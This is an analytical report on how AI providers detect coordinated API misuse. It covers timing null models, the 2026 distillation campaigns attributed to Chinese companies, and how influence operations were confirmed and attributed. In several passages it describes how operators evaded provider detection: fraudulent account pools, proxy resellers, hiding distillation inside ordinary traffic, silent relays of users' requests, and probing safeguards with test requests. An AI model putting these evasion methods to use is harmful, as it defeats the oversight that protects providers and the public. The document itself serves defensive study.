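The error grows when the analyst compares many accounts. A group of 100,000 unrelated office workers in one time zone contains about 5 billion pairs. Under a null model that spreads requests evenly over the day, the analyst would expect about 500 pairs to share ten minutes or more. About 50 million pairs actually would, and the analyst would mistake nearly all of them for coordination. The null model therefore has to include daily rhythm.

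High activity also makes unrelated users overlap in time. Two strangers who are each active in 1,000 minutes a week should share about 99 of them even if their activity is spread evenly. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, found a similar effect in the content that social media accounts share. In data on a Cuban propaganda operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity in their hashtags, about 0.74. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

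In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) tested how much the choice of null model matters for timing. They studied seven kinds of action, such as reposting a post or using a hashtag, in 26 propaganda operations whose accounts were already known. For each pair of accounts, they measured how soon one acted after the other on the same item and compared this with randomly generated times. They then calculated whether a fast algorithm should be able to detect the group.

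When the null model spread activity evenly over the whole period, 84% of the cases were rated as easy. That fell to 54% when the model kept each account's usual hours, and to 36% when it kept the rise and fall in each item's popularity. Part of the drop to 36% comes from gaps in the data, because many items had only two recorded users and no activity on those items can count as surprising under the model.

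The simpler null models recovered the known operations better than realistic ones did, because a model that accounts for ordinary office hours also treats a propaganda office's working hours as normal. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the simpler models did better because of the test data, in which the campaign accounts made no effort to match ordinary users' timing.

Their formulas also show how much harder detection becomes in a larger crowd. Let p be the chance that two independent accounts would act as closely together as a given pair did. The pair's score is −ln p − 1. If the analyst has compared every pair, a standard fast method can detect a small group of k accounts among n once the average score within the group exceeds

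√n / (k − 1).

For 50 accounts among 10,000, the average score has to be above 2.0, or a typical p of about 1 in 20. For the same 50 among a million, it has to be above 20.4, or a typical p of about 1 in 2 billion. An analyst should therefore first narrow the search, for example to accounts that use one prompt template, and then compare request times.

### Fans and activists also act together

Even a perfect null model can only rule out coincidence. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, points out that sports fans, protest movements and emergency services all coordinate online. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally and leave the seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as a breach of its rules on coordinated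 inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers didn't use fake accounts or mislead Facebook's users.

Mannocci and colleagues found in their survey that researchers use time windows ranging from one second to more than a week to decide whether actions count as simultaneous. Short windows tend to pick out tightly run operations, and longer ones also include spontaneous movements, so the choice of window partly determines what a study finds. They also complain that the field still lacks well-defined null models.

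Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, searched for schemes to inflate cryptocurrency prices. They linked Twitter accounts that posted in the same half-hours, ignored accounts with fewer than eight posts, and kept only the strongest 0.5% of links. Some of the groups appeared to be running such schemes. Others were spammers or advertisers coordinating for other purposes.

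In another of their case studies, the largest group on one day was 404 accounts using the same app. The app coordinated their activity by posting a message to President Trump on their behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. Pacheco and colleagues stress that their method does not reveal intent, and that a person still has to read what the group posted.

Algorithms that look for tight groups will nearly always find one. Iannucci and colleagues found groups denser than chance in almost all their data, whether or not those groups were the propaganda operation. When they combined all seven kinds of action, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the group belonged to the operation, depending on the null model used to define chance.

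The text of a conversation sometimes shows that people planned the timing. In "Helgoland Bite", an operation that wrote about the 2025 German election, users whose accounts appeared to come from Russia asked ChatGPT to translate short messages into German. According to OpenAI, some of these messages seem to have been about when to post.

### Machine-like regularity

People stop to read, eat and sleep, so the gaps between their requests vary widely. A script on a timer sends requests at almost equal intervals. An analyst can measure this variation by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. The result is near 0 for a timer, about 1 for requests that arrive at random, and usually well above 1 for a person who works in bursts.

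A low score mostly shows that the customer has scheduled a job, which is ordinary use on platforms like the one Zheng and colleagues studied.

Scheduled jobs also make it harder to find coordinated accounts by looking for ones that are active at the same time. Programmers often schedule jobs on the hour, so thousands of unrelated programs start together. If two strangers' programs each send one request at the start of every hour, they share all 168 of their active minutes in a week. An agent that runs continuously overlaps with every other account, and its night-time requests make its owner's working hours harder to infer.

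One remedy is to count only the times a person started a task, since Zheng and colleagues found that these still followed the working day. A provider can do this in its own chat app, but it is harder with an API customer, whose software may send a clerk's question and an automated nightly job in the same form.

Some campaigns automate their requests, and others type them by hand. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that the people behind the false job applications used looping scripts to produce résumés. In the Peer Review campaign, the volume and variety of the requests suggested that people were typing them. An analyst who looked only for automation would have missed that group and flagged many honest software companies.

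### Reactions to an event

What accounts do after an event can also reveal that they are connected. The most useful events are those only the operator would notice. Suppose a provider suspects forty accounts and closes ten of them on a Tuesday afternoon. Within two hours, 24 of the other 30 stop sending requests, and they send none for a week. If only one in ten similar accounts normally does this, we would expect about three of the 30 to stop by coincidence. The analyst should still check other accounts on the same networks, because a local internet failure could have cut them all off.

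Returning after a ban is a related sign. OpenAI banned accounts connected to a marketing company in the Philippines that had generated thousands of political comments, an operation it called "High Five". It believes the company then tried several times to come back, based on technical and behavioural signs it does not describe. A quick return alone would be weak evidence, since a customer banned by mistake might also open a new account within minutes.

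A change in use that follows a public event, such as a model release or the start of a school term, is harder to interpret because everyone can react to the event. Many honest customers switch to a new model when it comes out, so a switch like the one in a 2026 distillation campaign is evidence of coordination only if it is faster or more uniform than theirs.

Operators may also react to the detector. After Facebook introduced SynchroTrap, the number of accounts it caught each week through page likes and Instagram follows fell after the first month and then levelled off. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers had run out of accounts or paused to protect the ones they had left. The count would also have fallen if some attackers had learned to keep their accounts from acting at the same time, and it is impossible to tell from the detector's own figures which of these happened.

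## How did the distillation campaigns of 2026 appear in the traffic?

The largest published cases of coordinated misuse are distillation campaigns, which test how well shared details, similar prompts and timing work together as signs of coordination. During 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of covertly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which has not released the records behind them, so outsiders can check its arithmetic but not its counts.

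### Three campaigns in February

In February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, and its accounts were the most plainly linked. They shared payment methods and sent identical, synchronized patterns of traffic, which Anthropic interpreted as load balancing, or dividing one stream of work among many accounts. A company rollout could explain the shared payment methods and matching traffic, but not the content of the requests. Some had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, and others asked for harmless substitutes for questions about dissidents and party leaders. Many companies have a model grade answers, but few also need such substitutes unless they are training a chatbot that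 has to satisfy Chinese censors.

Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise. It used hundreds of accounts of different types to reach Claude by several routes, and its requests covered coding, data analysis, image understanding and computer control. Anthropic connected the campaign to the company through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. If "hundreds" means 500, the accounts averaged about 6,800 exchanges each, ten times the average across all three campaigns.

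MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. That is a narrow range, but many of Anthropic's honest customers want the same things.

Anthropic names three hallmarks of distillation: huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is valuable for training a model. The first two are harder to detect in the proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts, because it mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If each account in such a network sent 100 requests a day, ten of them for distillation, 90% of its traffic would be ordinary. The network would still collect 200,000 answers a day for training, but an analyst looking for accounts used mostly for distillation would find none.

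### Seven companies in September

Anthropic's September report describes much larger campaigns. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, added its figures up to roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for over 151 million between May and July, and Moonshot for over 23 million in the same months. DeepSeek sent over 12.1 million in 14 days of July. Zhipu accounts for about 3.4 million and Xiaomi for about 400,000. Anthropic gave no totals for MiniMax and SenseTime.

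Anthropic also published enough about four of the companies to work out how busy each account was. The table includes an earlier count for Alibaba, from a letter Anthropic sent to US senators on 10 June. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports the letter's figures.

| Traffic | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
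| Alibaba at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Alibaba in the June letter | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | About 26 |
| Zhipu, one data-cleaning process | Ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Zhipu, all attributed traffic | The same ten days | Over 3 million | 273 | About 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
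| Moonshot's relay of customer requests | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

These rates are rough, because a count of accounts and a count of exchanges may not cover the same traffic. Zhipu's rate is either 280 or 1,100, depending on whether the 273 accounts carried only the traffic of one process or everything that Anthropic attributed to the company. Moonshot's relay carried about 1.3% of the company's 23 million exchanges, so the relay's rate of six a day can't be used to estimate the rate for the rest.

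Accounts also open and close over time. If Anthropic closed each of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts after a single day, they averaged about 56 requests each on the day they were open. Since proxy accounts can serve several customers, an account that carried six of Moonshot's requests may also have sent hundreds for other people.

The two figures for Alibaba differ by a factor of more than 30, partly because one is a peak and the other an average. But the totals are also hard to reconcile. The letter's figures work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day up to 5 June. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have needed about 2.2 million a day for the next eight weeks. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after the period in the letter, or Anthropic later attributed older traffic to Alibaba that it had missed in June. In the second case, Anthropic had at first seen only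 part of its biggest known case, even while investigating it.

### What a daily limit would catch

The simplest defence against bulk collection is a limit on requests per account. A limit of 500 a day would have affected Alibaba's accounts at their peak. It would have affected Zhipu's on the larger count but not the smaller, and would not have affected the average Xiaomi or Moonshot account.

A much lower limit would mostly affect honest customers. A rate of 860 exchanges a day is only one every 100 seconds around the clock, and a coding agent that sends a request every 15 seconds reaches that total in about three and a half hours. Moonshot's relay had a much lower rate, which someone asking a chatbot a few questions over lunch would match.

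A limit still makes a campaign slightly harder to run. Under a cap of 500, Alibaba would have needed 6,000 accounts on its peak day instead of 3,500. That increase is modest for an operator with access to a network of 20,000, but each additional account is another chance to reveal a shared card or address.

In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, three US agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) recommend measures that depend less on a fixed number. They advise providers to compare usage with the type of subscription, and to watch for company-sized traffic and new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. OpenAI's figures showed that ordinary ChatGPT users build up their use over months, so an account that reaches its maximum on the first day stands out. However, a business that moves finished software from another provider also starts at maximum usage.

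Adding up traffic across a cluster of accounts catches more than any limit on single accounts. Moonshot's relay totaled about 30,000 requests a day. But the provider must find the cluster first, and a medium-sized software company could produce the same total.

### Requests from people who thought they were using Kimi

Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. This relay is the hardest of these cases to detect from traffic, because real people wrote the requests for their own purposes. Most of the accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

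Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same with selected users who had connected its models to coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi instead answered users with its own model, saved the conversations, and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data.

The usual signals do poorly against a live relay:

- **Prompts.** They are as varied as the customers, apart from a coding tool's built-in instructions, which its honest users send too.
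- **Timing.** A live relay passes requests on as they arrive, so the traffic should rise and fall with the customers' working day. Xiaomi's replays had no such need to follow anyone's day. Most of them began just as a free trial of one of its models was ending, a coincidence that an analyst could notice only by following Xiaomi's product news.
- **Volume.** Six requests per account per day is unremarkable.
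- **Shared details.** The false identities, stolen cards and proxies behind the accounts remain, and they are the best evidence available.

A legitimate app also forwards its customers' words to a model. The firm that drafts replies to complaints does this all day, and its customers may not know which model answers them. Moonshot differs from that firm in whether the provider allowed the access and whether the account owners were honest about who they were. Neither fact is in the prompts. Khilar's limit on detectors that use only prompts therefore applies fully here, since innocent traffic of the same kind is common.

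The content of requests might still show that a relay is splitting conversations across accounts. Software that continues a conversation through an API usually resends the earlier messages with each new one. If a relay sends successive messages through different accounts, the same growing conversation appears in several of them, which would rarely happen by chance. Anthropic has not said whether it saw this.

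Because of the relay, the traffic also contained evidence about people other than the operator. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether one person was behaving abnormally. Another was an engineer whose work for a state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords from several Chinese firms. Like the grant application that reached Claude through a reseller's account, these conversations did not describe the operator's own work. To discover this, Anthropic had to examine text from people who had not chosen to send it to the company.

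Two other companies obtained Claude's answers in ways that leave even less to detect. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from apps and routing services that stood between users and Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this setup that the service exists to collect exchanges for training. Customers' requests would look the same whether or not the reseller kept a copy, because any copying happens on the reseller's computers.

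### Half the traffic in 24 hours

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's February campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the US agencies took this as a sign that MiniMax was watching for releases and had prepared its systems in advance.

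Switching quickly to a new model isn't enough to show misuse. Every API request specifies a model, so a programmer can switch by changing one setting. Honest customers also have reason to switch quickly because they want better answers, and teams that compare models try to publish results within hours of a release.

The switch is better evidence that the accounts belonged together. The same reasoning applies to accounts that go inactive after a ban. If 90 of 100 accounts switch during the first day, when only about ten normally would, something connects them, though they could all belong to one honest company whose software reads a shared setting.

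"Nearly half" could also describe two different patterns. In one, almost half the accounts switched completely and the others didn't switch at all, which could happen among unrelated customers if the new model was popular. In the other, every account moved 45% to 50% of its requests. Unrelated customers would rarely be so uniform, so that pattern would suggest that one program was dividing the work. Anthropic has not said which pattern it saw.

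The analyst could also look at what the accounts asked after the switch. A distiller may send the new model many of the same tasks again to collect better answers, while most ordinary users move on to new work. But evaluation teams also repeat old tasks, so this check would rule out some customers without proving that any account was distilling. Anthropic attributed the campaign using metadata and infrastructure, and confirmed its timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

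### What Google, OpenAI and the US government reported

Other providers have published less about their traffic. Google cited an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare, which covers law and national security. At the rate of Alibaba's peak day, 100,000 exchanges would take about 48 minutes. A benchmark with 10,000 questions, run ten times, would produce the same number, so Google's count proves very little without information about what the queries contained and which accounts sent them.

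Just Security reports that Google's threat intelligence group saw distillation attacks increase over the preceding year. It also traces suspicion of DeepSeek to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

The US agencies' advisory of 8 September names six companies, five of which were also in Anthropic's September report. The sixth is StepFun. According to SecureWorld, it organised its access around pools of employee accounts and spread sessions among them. The advisory also lists signs of distillation, including similar registration and payment details, frequent changes of model, and thousands to millions of queries on one topic. Support for these signs from several US companies' experience would be valuable, but the agencies give no figures on how often honest customers match them.

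Parts of the advisory are also careless. It says DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and lists GPT-5 among the sources. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and run, so Moonshot could have distilled it on its own computers without opening an account anywhere. Neither error affects Anthropic's counts, but both are reasons not to treat the advisory as independent confirmation of every detail.

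### Lawful work that looks like distillation

Several ordinary jobs produce large numbers of repetitive requests on narrow subjects. A research group that evaluates a model sends it thousands of standard questions, often repeatedly and soon after the model's release. A retailer requests product descriptions in nightly batches. Companies also use models to grade other models' answers, or to invent training examples, such as fictional complaints for a program that sorts customer mail.

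Training on another model's outputs can be permitted. DeepSeek, for example, allows other developers to train on R1's outputs (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). Companies and open-source groups also commonly distill other systems in legitimate work and research (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

These jobs usually run on one account in the customer's own name, because an honest customer who needs more capacity can ask for it. Concealment is therefore better evidence of distillation than volume or repetition, but it is not proof. Zhang and colleagues found academic papers that used shadow APIs, some of them to test AI models. A test run through such a service would send repetitive questions through somebody else's fraudulent accounts. Those accounts would break the provider's rules even if nobody was training a competing model.

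The agencies also advise providers to make answers subtly worse for suspected distillers without telling them. A researcher mistaken for a distiller might then publish a poor score for a model that otherwise performs well. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators to be told of such changes, but this helps only those the provider has recognised.

### The dispute over the accusations

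The accused companies have said little and have not answered the published counts, though their silence is not an admission. None of the three companies accused in February responded to requests for comment, according to a news item on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. In September, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, 林 reported.

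The Chinese government has replied more forcefully. In July, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington called the US accusations "completely baseless", according to the Thai newspaper Thairath. In response to the advisory, the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The second point is true, and Anthropic agrees with it, but it doesn't address the complaint about false accounts. After Anthropic's September report, the foreign ministry said it opposed distorting facts to smear China, according to Now財經台's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

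Tian Feng, an expert interviewed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, disputed the June accusation against Alibaba. He said Anthropic was trying to hold back China's progress and protect a monopoly (Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. His objection concerns Anthropic's motives, and Chen and Zhang report no alternative explanation from him for the 25,000 accounts.

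Anthropic has a commercial interest in these cases because it competes with the companies it accuses. Jacob Klein, its head of threat research, told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation lets rivals shorten their research and may let them charge less. Klein also said that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models, according to 林. In February, Anthropic presented the campaigns as an argument for US export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. Critics can also point to how US companies obtained their training data. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

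The US government's involvement also brings in diplomacy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a White House memo on distillation in April, shortly before a planned visit by President Trump to Beijing. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that in July Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic's description of Moonshot's traffic two months later mainly concerns Anthropic's Opus models and doesn't mention Fable 5, so the published traffic figures don't support that charge.

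The harm is even harder to measure than the traffic. The agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. But how much the companies' models improved depends on which of the 190 million exchanges they kept and how they used them. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A large benefit is therefore plausible, but those experiments don't show how much of Qwen's or Kimi's ability came from Claude.

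The relays have also drawn scrutiny inside China. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported on 22 September that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude. The regulator had summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at those two, Stan reported, but had not decided on a penalty. An inquiry doesn't confirm the accusation, and Anthropic's own report prompted this one. But the regulator can demand the companies' internal records, which would show whether requests typed into Kimi were forwarded to Claude.

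## How is a suspicious cluster confirmed as a campaign?

Shared payment cards, similar prompts and matching hours of activity only give investigators a lead. Anthropic says its investigators then review the activity, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. The company uses the findings to improve its safeguards and shares some of the findings with governments and other companies. Confirmation often depends on evidence from outside the provider, because the provider usually can't see what happens to a text after a user copies it elsewhere.

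### From lead to ban

Anthropic credits outside tips in two of the nine influence operation cases in its September 2026 report. One tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. The other came from OpenAI, which had seen a banned operator return to its service. OpenAI began at least two of its own investigations, "Uncle Spam" and "No Bell", with leads from Meta. In "No Bell", it found a user writing articles about African politics, many of which appeared under the name of a scholar who doesn't seem to exist.

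Investigators then have to read enough of the conversations to see whether an innocent explanation fits. Anthropic used Clio and hierarchical summarisation to review large volumes of conversations in an earlier set of cases. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries.

A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets, many of them praising a government minister. The user promoted retail brands with an identical template, so a search for the template would also have found adverts for those brands. Anthropic had to look outside its own records to find the clusters of fake accounts on X that were amplifying the praise.

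Once investigators have confirmed one account, its peculiarities can help them find others. A person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, using a program that asked each time for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic lists this format among the operation's *indicators*, the traces that other investigators can search for. In another case, the accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. Anthropic linked them to an exiled Iranian opposition movement because they used the same AI agent platform and the same written playbook, and at least four of the people involved worked for the movement's media.

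Attribution is a separate judgement, since a provider can ban an account without knowing who owns it. Anthropic has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. It has only low confidence that a contractor, rather than a Chinese state agency, was tracking Uyghurs in Syria. Sometimes outside information identifies the operator. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that, according to other researchers, was also used to send phishing messages. In another case, OpenAI (2025) connected malware developers to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the developers posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups.

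A ban may achieve little on its own. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with a different model, so banning the consultant didn't switch it off. Other companies can sometimes stop misuse that is beyond the AI provider's control. In the ScopeCreep case, OpenAI worked with the site hosting the fake gaming tool to have it removed.

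### Following the text to where it appears

Unlike other investigators of propaganda, a provider knows exactly what its model wrote and can search for those words online. In "Fish Food", an operation linked to a Russian network called Rybar, one prompt produced seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, none with a declared connection to Rybar. Strangers often send the same prompt, but they would hardly ever publish six texts from a single batch by chance.

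The match shows that text from ChatGPT reached those accounts, but OpenAI could not confirm how. The accounts also seem to have posted material that OpenAI's models had not written. They might belong to Rybar, its clients or sympathisers who received the text from someone else.

In "Sneer Review", an operation that probably originated in China, users generated comments for TikTok and X. One target was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment. The operation posted a TikTok video that falsely accused Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI counted 220 comments that the users had generated about the video, and 199 comments were visible on it. OpenAI took this to suggest that most of the visible ones were AI-generated.

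The two counts don't prove this on their own, because an operator can discard drafts or post them elsewhere. But even if a third of the 220 drafts never reached the video, the rest would make up 74% of the visible comments. The operation's share would fall below half only if it left out at least 121 drafts. Comparing the wording of each visible comment with the drafts would give the exact share.

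OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more cases. In "Data Center Bandwagon", users asked in Chinese for English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted them alongside links to real news stories. In "Tech and Tariffs", users asked for cartoons attacking American trade policy, and specified that they should show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. The evidence was that people who prompted in Chinese had written comments for accounts posing as Americans. The opinions themselves were not evidence against anyone, because many Americans sincerely worry about electricity bills.

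OpenAI also connected Tech and Tariffs to a group of X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted anything OpenAI's models wrote, so there was no text to match. But they had repeatedly interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and members of both groups had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that post looked fake and dated from late 2025. This is weaker evidence than matching text, and OpenAI calls the connection only likely. OpenAI also had a stake, since the false claims were about its own product, but X appears to have suspended the accounts independently.

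OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a case where the generated text was only a small part of the deception. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an expert community based in Israel, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI found the posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and followed them to the institute's website.

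ChatGPT had not written the website's articles. The investigators reviewed 36 that the site linked to named experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. Another referred to Germany's "traffic-light" coalition as the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Anyone could have checked these details on the website, but the ChatGPT accounts gave OpenAI a reason to look.

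A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They may have been partners, or the operators may have deceived them too, so a link to the institute is not enough to accuse someone of taking part.

### Operators who describe their own work

Some operators reveal how they work when they ask the model to write or edit internal documents. In Sneer Review, users generated a performance review that described how they had set up and run the operation, including its timeline and how they maintained its accounts. The review closely matched the activity OpenAI saw on social media. The Data Center Bandwagon users uploaded work reports about building credible fake accounts and keeping them from being removed. OpenAI concluded that these users were probably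 a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments in China.

These documents may still not show who the users worked for. One Sneer Review user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this. A Tech and Tariffs user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. Other prompts used terms from China's public security system, but OpenAI could not determine which institution the users belonged to.

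A work report is better evidence that an operation is organised than that it succeeds, because staff have reason to exaggerate their results. Investigators therefore look for details they can check. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

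The report claimed that the operation had launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found a small number of posts using the hashtag on several sites from late October onwards, next to cartoons that fitted the report's themes. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had no generated text to match them against. But people with no connection to each other would be unlikely to invent such an odd phrase at the same time.

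OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove all of the user's other claims. One was that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments. This claim is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

### Threat reports as evidence

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month (OpenAI, 2025). These cases show that campaigns exist and how some of them work, but they aren't a representative sample. Anthropic says that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity. Readers therefore can't learn how common campaigns are, or whether most of them are political, by counting the published cases.

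The reports also rarely name the signal that first triggered detection. Anthropic attributes most of its influence cases to "internal detections" or "internal investigations" without giving more detail. Investigators may have noticed the features it describes only after they had started looking, so those features wouldn't necessarily work as a detector.

A signal that appears in every confirmed campaign may be just as common among innocent accounts, so investigators need a comparison group. Accounts in both clusters in the June 2026 report prompted in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, services that hide a user's location. But OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so ordinary users there have to hide their location too. Among those users, the two signals are almost useless for identifying who belongs to a campaign. Activity during working hours, which OpenAI cites in other cases, has the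 same problem. Published cases help to estimate how often campaigns show a signal, but calculating the likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often innocent accounts show it.

In its work on biology, Anthropic gave a rare look at cases that turned out to be harmless. It searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In this search, an affiliation that would look damning in a case study was usually harmless, though Anthropic did not say exactly how many efforts it found concerning.

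None of these reports gives a miss rate either. Tips from outsiders show that providers miss some campaigns, but a campaign that nobody finds will not appear in any report.

### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published collection of cases from one provider has the same problems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to classify. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave them 13,873 observations. Two thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 had used it for "lateral movement", which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

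Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. It measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

Attackers may well have become more dangerous, but better detection could produce the same rise. Suppose that in each half-year 11,000 low-risk accounts and 2,000 riskier ones misuse the model, and the attackers don't change at all. Only the provider's ability to catch and document the riskier accounts improves:

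| | First half | Second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk accounts in the study | 2% of 11,000 = 220 | 2% of 11,000 = 220 |
| Riskier accounts in the study | 5.5% of 2,000 = 110 | 14% of 2,000 = 280 |
| Riskier share of the study | 33% | 56% |

Better detection would explain the whole rise only if the provider had become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. A smaller improvement would explain part of it. For example, if the provider had become 1.5 times better, the share would have reached only about 46% without that improvement.

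Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also point to a shift in attackers' requests, away from phishing and toward searching for accounts inside a network. That shift fits their explanation, but a detector that had become better at noticing activity inside networks would produce the same pattern. The risk score also draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a better classifier might raise an account's score even if the account's behaviour had not changed.

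Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), omits the caveat about detection. Comparing future years will be harder still, because Anthropic has since used the study to improve its detection of the highest-risk users. A repeat of the study may find more such users even if attackers stay the same.

### What providers could publish

Providers have good reasons to keep some details secret. The Data Center Bandwagon reports on Facebook show that operators study detection systems. In one distillation case, a company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests to test ways of extracting its reasoning, then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. If a provider published its exact signals and thresholds, such operators would not need to experiment.

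Publication can also hurt people who may have done nothing wrong. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents in its biology cases because the people involved were working scientists and it did not claim that they intended harm. In the dating-app case, it published only infrastructure that it believed the operator controlled, and gave Apple and Google the details specific to their app stores directly.

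But these reasons don't apply to totals. A provider could publish how many clusters it flagged in a year, how many its staff reviewed, how many turned out to be innocent, and how many bans it reversed on appeal. It could also keep an old detector running alongside the new one and report the trend in each. If the share of high-risk accounts rose only in the new detector's results, better detection would be the more likely explanation.

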